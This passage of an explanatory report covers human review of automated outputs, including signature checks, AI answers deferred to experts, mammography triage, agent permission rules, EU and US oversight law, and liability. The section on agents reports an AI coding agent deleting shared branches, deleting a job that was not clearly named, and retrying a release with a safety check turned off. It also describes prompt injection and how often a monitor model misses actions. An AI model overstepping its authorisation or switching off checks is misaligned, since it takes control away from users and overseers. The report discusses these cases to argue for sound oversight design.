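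Elections have a deadline, and much of the work arrives at once. Nearly 90% of California's ballots now come by mail, many of them at the last minute, according to KALW's *California election officials prepare for another long ballot count* (2026). A new law pushes counties to count most ballots within 13 days, and the state has provided $40 million to help. To reduce the queue, more than 30 counties also let voters scan their own postal ballots at a voting site. Placer County's registrar says this cut the county's processing by three and a half days in November 2024, when about a quarter of its voters voted in person.

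California officials must make the two findings needed to reject a signature even when they are short of time, but a slow review leaves the voter less time to respond. For a regular statewide election, officials have until 14 days after the election to send the notice, and the voter's statement must arrive within 22 days of the election. A voter has 18 days to reply, including time in the post, if the notice goes out on the fourth day, but only eight if it goes out on the last permitted day. This is one reason San Bernardino's registrar urged people in 2026 to return their ballots early, as Inland Empire Community News' *San Bernardino County Voters Urged to Return Ballots Before Nov. 3* reports.

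An election office may use less automation when it is busiest. In Arapahoe County, Colorado, the signature machine also "only accepts" signatures and never rejects them, the county's elections director told The Colorado Sun in 2020. The county planned to use it only for early ballots and have people check every signature on election day and the day before. The most ballots were likely to arrive on those days, so the county needed its largest group of reviewers trained and available beforehand.

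## Asking for review of AI answers and actions

An AI's answer to a question usually takes longer to check than a transcription, because there is no page to compare it with. Sending doubtful answers to an expert can still prevent many errors if the expert does better than the AI on the hard questions. Actions need a different rule, because an AI agent (a system that runs commands or sends messages by itself) can assign high confidence to an action that nobody authorised or that nobody can undo.

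### Checking without a page

A clerk can compare "3,000" with the cheque in seconds. If an AI answers a tax question or summarises a patient's history, the reviewer has to redo the work or find outside evidence, such as the tax rules or a test result. If this takes 30 minutes instead of 30 seconds, a review might cost $12 instead of $0.20. Assuming the same catch and spoil rates as the clerk's and a loss of $50 per error, a review is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27%, compared with 1% for a handwritten field. If an error costs $5,000, the 27% threshold falls to 0.8%.

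One answer can also contain many claims. If a report makes 40 statements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the report has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Reviewers can't tell from a single confidence score for the whole report which statements to check. Scoring each statement separately helps, but one wrong figure early in a calculation can make every later step wrong, even if each looks sound.

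The error may also cause a loss before anyone reviews it. A bank can hold a flagged cheque until a clerk has read it, but a person may act on a chatbot's answer immediately, and nobody can recall an email that an agent has sent.

### Sending hard maths questions to an expert

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested a way to choose which of a reasoning model's answers should go to an expert. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its output tends to be longer when the answer is likely to be wrong, so they used output length as the measure of uncertainty. To send 10% of questions to the expert, for example, they would set the cutoff at the length that 10% of outputs exceed. They tried this on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems.

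| Model | Errors without an expert | Errors among answers the expert didn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 2.8% | Under 1% with 7.5% of questions sent |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | About 4% with 7.5% sent, 3% with 20% sent |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.8% | No improvement |

Qwen3 got 14 of the 500 questions wrong, and roughly ten of those errors were among the 38 or so questions that went to the expert. This used the expert's time efficiently, but with so few errors, the result could easily differ on another set of questions. The signal failed with o3, so one that works for some models may not work for others. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's own training methods weakened the link between length and error.

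Reasoning models are also slow, taking between 68 and 126 seconds per question in this study. In a second design, the faster Llama 3.1 405B received every question first. Depending on its confidence, it answered, passed the question to the reasoning model or sent it straight to the expert. When 60% of questions bypassed the reasoning model, the average delay fell by 37% with R1 and 38% with Qwen3. The models' average speeds implied reductions of 46% and 50%, but the questions that reached the reasoning model were harder than average and took longer, an effect the researchers call latency drag.

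The extra speed greatly reduced accuracy. Averaged over systems that sent between 0% and 20% of questions to the expert, the error rate on the remaining questions rose from about 1% to 7% with Qwen3, and from about 4% to 9% with R1. An organisation that pays for an expert because it can't tolerate 3% of answers being wrong should probably accept the delay.

These figures also assume that the expert answers instantly and is always right. If the expert took ten minutes per question, sending them 7.5% of questions would add 45 seconds to the average delay, more than the 33 seconds the faster design saved with R1. The expert may also struggle with the same questions as the AI. Zellinger and Thomson advise choosing experts by testing them on the kinds of questions the AI gets wrong, since an exam full of easy questions could select the wrong people.

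*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows what can happen when the checker makes mistakes, although the checker here is another AI model, Gemma 4 31B. The small model alone got 89 of 1,218 answers wrong. Its confidence was a good guide, since only 25 of those errors were in the 80% of answers with the highest confidence. Handing the least confident 10% to Gemma reduced the total to 81 errors, but handing over half raised it to 150. Gemma was less accurate than the small model overall, so it helped only with the hardest cases. This is why learning to defer compares the checker's error rate with the model's.

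Experts can also run out of time. In Saketos and colleagues' model, once the queue for experts is full, the system has to accept the next answer, however doubtful.

### Mammograms that an AI leaves to radiologists

It can take a biopsy to settle whether a woman has cancer, because a second look at her mammogram may not be enough, and a missed cancer may be discovered only years later. In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists therefore read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when some of these radiologists used an AI system, in a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites.

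The system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. It left the rest to the radiologists without a prediction. If a radiologist judged an examination tagged highly suspicious to be normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist had already formed an opinion without the alert and could then accept or reject it.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). About one in 11 of the software's alerts (204 of 2,233) led to a cancer diagnosis.

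The effect on workload is less certain, because radiologists still read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others, but clear images may be quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't time the readings done without AI. The researchers estimate that leaving the tagged examinations unread would have cut the number of readings by 56.7%, with detection still 16.7% higher than without AI. However, radiologists using the system found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal, and screening would have missed these if the examinations had gone unread.

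The increase in detection is also uncertain. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. Before the researchers corrected for this, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it. More than half of the corrected increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, which might never have harmed some of the women. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

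In a Spanish trial, examinations of 31,301 women went through both standard reading and a workflow in which radiologists did not read the low-risk ones. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the workflow reduced workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. About seven more women were recalled for tests for each additional cancer detected.

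Better evidence about missed cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports results for 105,934 women. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, so AI screening was no worse on this measure. AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

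Disagreement between the AI and a person, rather than doubt, can trigger a review. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a US system that sends an examination to a breast-imaging specialist if the AI flags it as suspicious but the radiologist doesn't recall the woman. This added a review for 8.0% of 208,891 examinations. After the system was introduced, cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000, and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. Most of the researchers work for the company behind the system, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

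### Confident actions that still need approval

Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of what can go wrong. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and it tried to delete branches from a shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. When a safety check stopped the agent from releasing some software, it tried again with the check turned off.

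A confidence score might not have stopped any of these. A high score can mean that the command will work, or that it fits the user's goal, without showing that the user would allow it. Confidence scores also don't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, because the agent may follow those instructions with high confidence.

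Doubt can also lead an agent to ask for a review that isn't worth requesting. If it is unsure how to word a comment in a file, and the user can restore the old version in seconds, the agent may as well go ahead without asking.

The agent should also ask early. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing a task to a person is most useful before the agent commits to a course of action, because the effects of its actions accumulate. Sometimes the agent can just ask a question and keep the task. It should ask the question whose answer would most help it decide what to do, which may not be about what it is least sure of. For example, "Which job do you want to cancel?" is more useful than a question about the cancellation command.

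### A rule for when an agent should ask

An organisation can combine doubt with permission, reversibility and the size of the loss in three steps:

1. Check permission. Block the action if a policy forbids it. If the user hasn't clearly authorised this action on this target, ask, whatever the agent's confidence.
2. Estimate the loss, L, if the action turns out to be a mistake. This depends on u, the chance that someone will notice and undo it in time: L = u × cost of undoing it + (1 − u) × full loss.
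3. Ask if the chance of a mistake, p, is above r ÷ (c × L), where r is the cost of interrupting someone and c is the share of mistakes that person would catch.

The last step uses the earlier cost rule without the spoil rate, on the assumption that wrongly refusing a good action causes only a short delay. If a refusal could do real harm, as with an urgent repair, the organisation should include the spoil rate.

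Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. Interrupting the user would cost $2, and the user would catch 90% of mistakes. A wrong deletion would destroy $5,000 of work unless someone spent $4 restoring a backup.

| Situation | L | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will certainly restore the backup in time | $4 | 56% |
| 95% chance that someone will restore it in time | $254 | 0.9% |
| No backup | $5,000 | 0.04% |

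A backup is therefore a much weaker reason to skip asking if a mistake could go unnoticed until it is too late. Without a backup, the limit on the error rate is so low that a confidence score can't realistically justify not asking. Showing that the agent's error rate is below that limit would take about 6,700 checked deletions without an error, so the agent should ask every time.

The table applies the rule to four other actions.

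| Action | Agent's confidence | Deciding factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a comment in a project file | Low | Authorised and easy to undo | Go ahead |
| Email a customer's balance | Low | Authorised, but nobody can recall the email | Ask |
| Delete shared branches after a vague request | High | Not clearly authorised | Ask |
| Upload private code to a public site | High | Forbidden by policy | Block |

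Anthropic's own system applies some of the same tests. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, partly because users can review the edits through version control. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which applies more than 20 rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data to outsiders and bypassing a review. The second model then checks whether the user authorised the action. The criteria do not include the agent's own confidence.

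### How often users approve an agent's requests

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command or change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because they found more in them to disagree with.

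An experiment gives stronger evidence that people overlook danger. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The second AI model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

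The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The comparison also comes from the company that sells the product. Even so, a catch rate near 13.6% greatly reduces the value of asking. In the example with the unreliable backup, it would raise the limit on p from 0.9% to 5.8%. Asking about fewer actions may therefore make each request more useful, if people then read the requests more carefully.

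Many users had already stopped reading the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August, and in October Anthropic said it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

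The second model can miss dangerous actions too. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Checking for permission may therefore be the hardest part of the rule to automate.

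Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the second model. A human reviewer should likewise look at the command and its target, because an agent's explanation is not independent evidence that its action is safe.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each action when the agent reviews other teams' code on his behalf. He decides when to check based on who would be affected, regardless of how confident the agent is.

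## What the law requires of a human check

The EU's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but a system that only reads handwriting is unlikely to count as high-risk. European data protection law already restricts decisions made by a machine alone, and a decision can still fall into that category if a person signs it. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. They apply before anyone suffers harm, and compensation is a separate matter.

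### What the provider must build

The AI Act is a 2024 regulation that puts detailed duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what those people must be able to do. The right-hand column suggests how the provider of a handwriting reader could meet each requirement.

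| The overseer must be able to | For a handwriting reader, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Error rates for each kind of field and script |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Examples of wrong readings that look plausible |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 95% means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A box for typing another reading |
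| Interrupt the system | A button that stops readings from taking effect |

The provider can build these safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. But Article 14 doesn't set a confidence threshold, a catch rate or a share of outputs to review. It requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, and EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

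Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions one. But the Act only requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias, which a provider could take to mean a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading, because the same article requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that doesn't change anyone's behaviour doesn't meet that requirement.

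The wording covers reviewers who accept too much of the system's output but not those who reject too much, so a provider may find it safer to encourage reviewers to overrule the system. The deployer and the people affected would then bear the consequences, since reviewers who change too many correct readings can leave more errors than there would be without review.

### What the deployer must staff

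The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who can see that 3,000 should be 300 but isn't allowed to change it lacks the authority. A clerk who has only 3.5 seconds per image may lack the support, though the article doesn't specify how much time is enough.

The deployer also has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Six months would be too short for a pension office, where a misread date of birth could go unnoticed until the person retires.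 If the system makes or helps make decisions about people in one of the areas the Act lists, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system.

Automation bias can come from the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, or from the workload, the training and how reviewers are held to account, which the deployer controls. But only the provider's article mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that deployers must deal with the causes they control. Courts haven't had to decide this, because the duties don't apply yet.

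The EU originally set these rules to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and a year later for AI in products covered by EU safety law. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Systems on the market before a cut-off date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

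### Whether a handwriting reader is high-risk

A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* classifies a system as high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. A system is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and border control. Annex III does not list turning handwriting into text.

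An archive that transcribes 18th-century letters is therefore outside the high-risk rules, but a benefits office that uses a machine to read handwritten claims may be covered. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, and reading claims could be part of that work.

A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it meets one of four conditions:

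- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Recital 53 of the Act, which helps explain the exemption, gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and a handwriting reader does something close to that. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that a system for visa files could be exempt if it converts scanned documents into text for indexing and sorts them into fixed folders. The Commission would also exempt software that translates benefit claims, because translation is a necessary step but doesn't decide whether the person qualifies.

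The table applies the draft to several uses. Its last two rows closely follow the Commission's own examples, while the first three are inferences from the list and the exemptions.

| Use | Probable status |
|---|---|
| An archive transcribes old letters | Not listed |
| A bank reads the amounts on cheques | Not listed |
| A benefits office turns claims into text, and a case handler reads the original forms | Listed but exempt |
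| The system also flags claims that may be fraudulent | High-risk |
| The system also recommends whether to pay | High-risk |

These answers could change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

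Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. In the Commission's fraud example, a case handler investigates every flagged claim, but the system is still high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a payment. A person's role matters only as evidence that the machine's task is procedural or preparatory. For example, the Commission would exempt a tool that transcribes and summarises a benefits interview, provided the case handler was present and can check the summary.

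That condition could cause trouble for an office that reviews only flagged fields. Suppose a benefit ends at a monthly income of €1,000, and the machine misreads €300 as €3,000 with high confidence, so the field isn't flagged. This transcription error alone could get the claim refused. Under the draft, a procedural function linked to a high-risk system can be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed in outputs that materially influence how someone examines the case. An office that sends unchecked incomes to an AI system for judging eligibility would struggle to meet that test. It would have a stronger argument for exemption if the case handler compared the income with the form before deciding.

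A listed system loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Scoring how likely a writer is to commit fraud would be profiling, but a confidence score for a reading isn't, because it evaluates the reading and not the writer.

General-purpose models raise another difficulty because their makers advertise them for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, a model's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests the model is suitable for them. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. A benefits office might do this if it bought a model to transcribe letters and then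 used it to judge claims.

The provider decides whether a system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misused the exemption to avoid the rules. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the law because no one has to address automation bias in an exempt system, although people may rely too heavily on a system that its provider meant only to support them.

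### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

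An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it had weighted her information, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the woman could have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA denied having made a decision.

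Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment broadly to mean that a decision can count as automated if the machine's output was decisive, even if the person responsible has real power to change it. An organisation could therefore meet the oversight duties in the AI Act and still breach Article 22.

Unlike a credit score, a transcription doesn't predict anything about the person. But a benefits office could have software read the claimant's income from a handwritten form, apply the eligibility rule and draft a refusal for an officer to sign. If the officer signs without looking at the form, the refusal is probably automated in practice.

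How often an officer signs drafts unchanged is poor evidence of whether the officer checks them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A careful officer who catches 90% of the wrong drafts and spoils no correct ones will sign 98.2% of all drafts unchanged, and one who reads nothing will sign 100%. The office would learn more from how the officer handles drafts that the office knows are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. They add that it is still unclear how much human involvement Article 22 requires.

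### The duty to keep personal data accurate

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate given the purpose for which it uses them. This duty covers readings whether or not a clerk reviewed them. It doesn't cover the archive's 18th-century letters, because the GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data.

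"Every reasonable step" doesn't mean that every reading must be right. The cost rule from earlier could help an office explain why it checks some fields and not others, but only if the office counts the claimant's loss from an error as well as its own.

People can also demand corrections under Article 16. A claimant who learns that the office has recorded an income of 3,000 can ask it to enter 300. The office can settle the matter quickly if it kept an image of the form.

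These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. That is normally the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider's oversight duties under the AI Act don't make it a joint controller without a specific contract, because the provider usually has no influence over what the deployer does with particular people's data.

### Definitions in the UK and California

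The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with a test of "meaningful human involvement". A decision without such involvement is solely automated, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must examine, but ministers can issue regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

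California's rules, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if the person deciding meets three conditions:

- The person knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The person reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information.
- The person has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

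| | What counts as a human decision | What happens otherwise | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | One that doesn't draw strongly on an automated result | Prohibited, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| UK | One with meaningful human involvement | Mostly allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data such as health records | In force since February 2026 |
| California | One that meets the three conditions | The business must give notice and usually offer an opt-out or a human appeal | In force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

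The California rules apply to significant decisions by businesses, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or health care. They do not apply to a public benefits office, but the UK and EU rules cover public bodies too.

Suppose a lender's software reads a handwritten loan application and recommends a refusal, and an employee who sees only the recommendation clicks "accept". This check does not meet California's second condition, because the application itself is relevant information. The decision would probably also fail the UK test, and it would probably count as automated in the EU under the SCHUFA judgment. If the employee also reads the application, the answer is clearest under the California rules, while the EU outcome depends on how much weight the recommendation carried.

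California's conditions cover what reviewers know, do and may change, but not how well they catch errors. The participants in the heart-sound experiment arguably met all three conditions, yet in the last block they caught only 58% of the AI's errors.

### Criticism of oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they fail in two ways: people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because a reviewer appears to make them safe. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also warns that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all.

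Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting a system. The public would then have a chance to review both. For a benefits office, this would mean testing whether its clerks catch known errors before the system handles real claims.

Another objection is that the AI Act names automation bias, which regulators can't easily test for. If a reviewer approves one wrong reading, the cause could be automation bias, fatigue or an ambiguous stroke. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely proves bias, and that recreating the conditions in an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of bias, such as time stamps showing hurried decisions.

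It can also be unclear what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. A reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics, so missing the provider's threshold doesn't prove the reviewer wrong.

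Handwriting largely avoids that second problem, because the page usually shows the right answer. An office could take 200 fields that its machine misread and randomly split them into two groups of 100. For one group, reviewers would see the image and the machine's wrong reading; for the other, only the image. If they got 30 wrong in the first group and five in the second, seeing the machine's reading would have raised their error rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 35. At 20 cents a review, the test would cost $40 in clerks' time.

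The lack of a required result also makes the duty hard to enforce, since a company can appoint a trained reviewer without learning whether the reviews are any good. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Spain's AI agency has published guidance on Article 14, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, and the European Commission plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, so McClune's complaint that nobody explains how to comply with the duty or enforce it is too strong.

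There are still good reasons to keep the duty. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies three arguments for human oversight: it can reduce errors and bias, it makes an identifiable person accountable, and it lets someone consider individual circumstances. The article finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

The first argument depends on the reviewers' catch and spoil rates, which can be poor. The third is stronger. A claimant may really have received €3,000 last month, but only once, from selling a car. A case handler with the authority to ask can find that out, but even the most accurate reader can't get it from the handwriting. Accountability is also useful if the reviewer has enough time and power to change the result, but otherwise the reviewer merely takes the blame.

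Green's criticism therefore supports testing oversight more than abolishing it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. They say the best approach could be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias, but doubt that lawmakers would impose such an expensive requirement on every high-risk system. That doubt is reasonable for systems that judge job applicants or asylum claims, but testing whether handwriting reviewers catch mistakes might cost less than a single $50 error, so expense is a weak reason not to do it.

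## Who is liable when an error gets through

A person harmed by an error will usually claim first against the organisation that used the AI system, because it chose the threshold, the reviewers and their workload. The provider may also have to pay, depending on the country and the kind of loss. A patient injured by a misread dose has several ways to claim, often more than a customer who loses money to a misread payment, though US banking rules make some payment losses much easier to recover.

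### Routes to compensation

| Route | Who pays | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | A duty of care, carelessness and harm that resulted from it |
| Employer's liability | The reviewer's employer | That the reviewer was negligent at work |
| Professional duty | The doctor or pharmacist, and often their employer | Work below the standard of a competent colleague |
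| Product liability | The maker of the product | A defect and the harm it caused, but usually not carelessness |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A broken promise and the loss that followed |

A clinic could be negligent if it never tested the handwriting recognition software on its own prescriptions, or if it gave reviewers too little time. It also has to pay for harm caused by a careless reviewer it employs, however well it chose and trained that person. If the reviewers work for a contractor, the contractor is normally liable for their carelessness instead, and a patient suing the clinic has to show that the clinic itself was careless.

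Professionals have to meet a higher standard. A court would compare a pharmacist who approved a dose with a competent pharmacist, who knows the usual doses. It wouldn't expect a data-entry clerk to know them, but a clinic that had a clerk check doses could be negligent for choosing an unqualified reviewer.

Negligence law protects people better against injury and property damage than against purely financial loss. French law generally allows claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. German law mostly requires something more, such as a contract or the breach of a law meant to protect the claimant. English courts and most US courts allow such claims only in limited situations, for example when the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's affairs.

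In the EU, the GDPR fills part of this gap, because Article 82 lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation. Someone who lost benefits because an office recorded €300 as €3,000 could sue if the office had broken its duty to keep data accurate, though the misreading alone might not prove that the office had broken this duty.

US federal law bars negligence claims against the government over lost or misdirected mail, so a sender can't sue if a postal machine or the worker typing in addresses misreads an address.

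### Doses that a pharmacist should have questioned

The person who wrote the page can also be liable. Healthcare Risk Management's *Poor handwriting on scrip brings negligence ruling* describes a Texas case from 1999 in which a cardiologist, Ramachandra Kolluru, prescribed 20 mg of the angina drug Isordil every six hours. The pharmacist misread the drug's name and supplied Plendil, a blood pressure drug, at the same dose. The patient, Ramon Vasquez, therefore took 80 mg of Plendil a day, when the daily maximum is 10 mg. He had a heart attack after one day and later died.

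A jury awarded his family $450,000. *Compensation awarded for death after illegible prescription* (Charatan, 2000) reports that the doctor and the pharmacist each had to pay half. California Healthline's *FATAL Rx* instead reports that the pharmacy settled out of court and that the doctor's $225,000 was punitive damages. In both accounts, the doctor had to pay even though someone else misread the prescription.

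The doctor's lawyer, Max Wright, maintained that the wrong drug hadn't caused the death. He also called a physician who testified that he could read the prescription. According to Wright, the jurors had the prescription in front of them, couldn't read it and stopped believing the witness. An organisation that tells a jury that handwriting was clear, or that its reviewer made a reasonable guess when it was ambiguous, should expect the jurors to look at the image and decide for themselves.

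The pharmacist could have caught this error without reading the handwriting any better, because the dose was eight times the maximum for the drug supplied. A simple range check in software would have flagged it too.

Courts also expect pharmacists to notice a wrong dose that is legible. *Physician and Pharmacist Liability* describes a cardiologist who prescribed 1,200 mg of amiodarone three times a day, when 400 mg was typical. The pharmacist filled the prescription as written, and the patient had a stroke after the first dose. The jury awarded $1 million, holding the physician responsible for $750,000 and the pharmacist for $250,000. In another case, a technician typed the wrong dose of methadone and the pharmacist didn't notice. The patient died, and the pharmacy and pharmacist settled for $325,000. The second case is similar to a reviewer approving an AI's wrong reading, although a person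 made the original mistake and a settlement doesn't set a precedent.

### Cheques encoded with the wrong amount

In the United States, a uniform commercial rule on cheques avoids most arguments about carelessness. Under Massachusetts's version, the Legislature's *Section 4-209*, anyone who encodes information on a cheque after it has been issued guarantees the information's accuracy to the banks that later handle the cheque.

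Suppose a shop deposits the $300 cheque and its bank encodes the amount as $3,000. The customer's bank pays out $3,000 but can normally charge the customer only the authorised $300. It has to return $2,700 to the account, and can then claim that loss from the shop's bank. It doesn't have to show who was careless, or whether a machine or a clerk added the extra zero.

The Alabama Supreme Court enforced this guarantee in a dispute between two banks. Troy Bank sued Citizens Bank over losses from Citizens Bank's encoding error, according to FindLaw's copy of the decision. The rule entitles the claimant to its loss plus expenses. Citizens Bank replied that Troy Bank had missed a midnight deadline for sending notice, and the trial court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the guarantee shifted liability for the error, according to LexBlog.

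The guarantee puts the loss on the encoding bank, which can most easily prevent it because it chooses the machine, the threshold and the reviewers. The guarantee protects other banks but does not directly protect customers.

### The Hand formula

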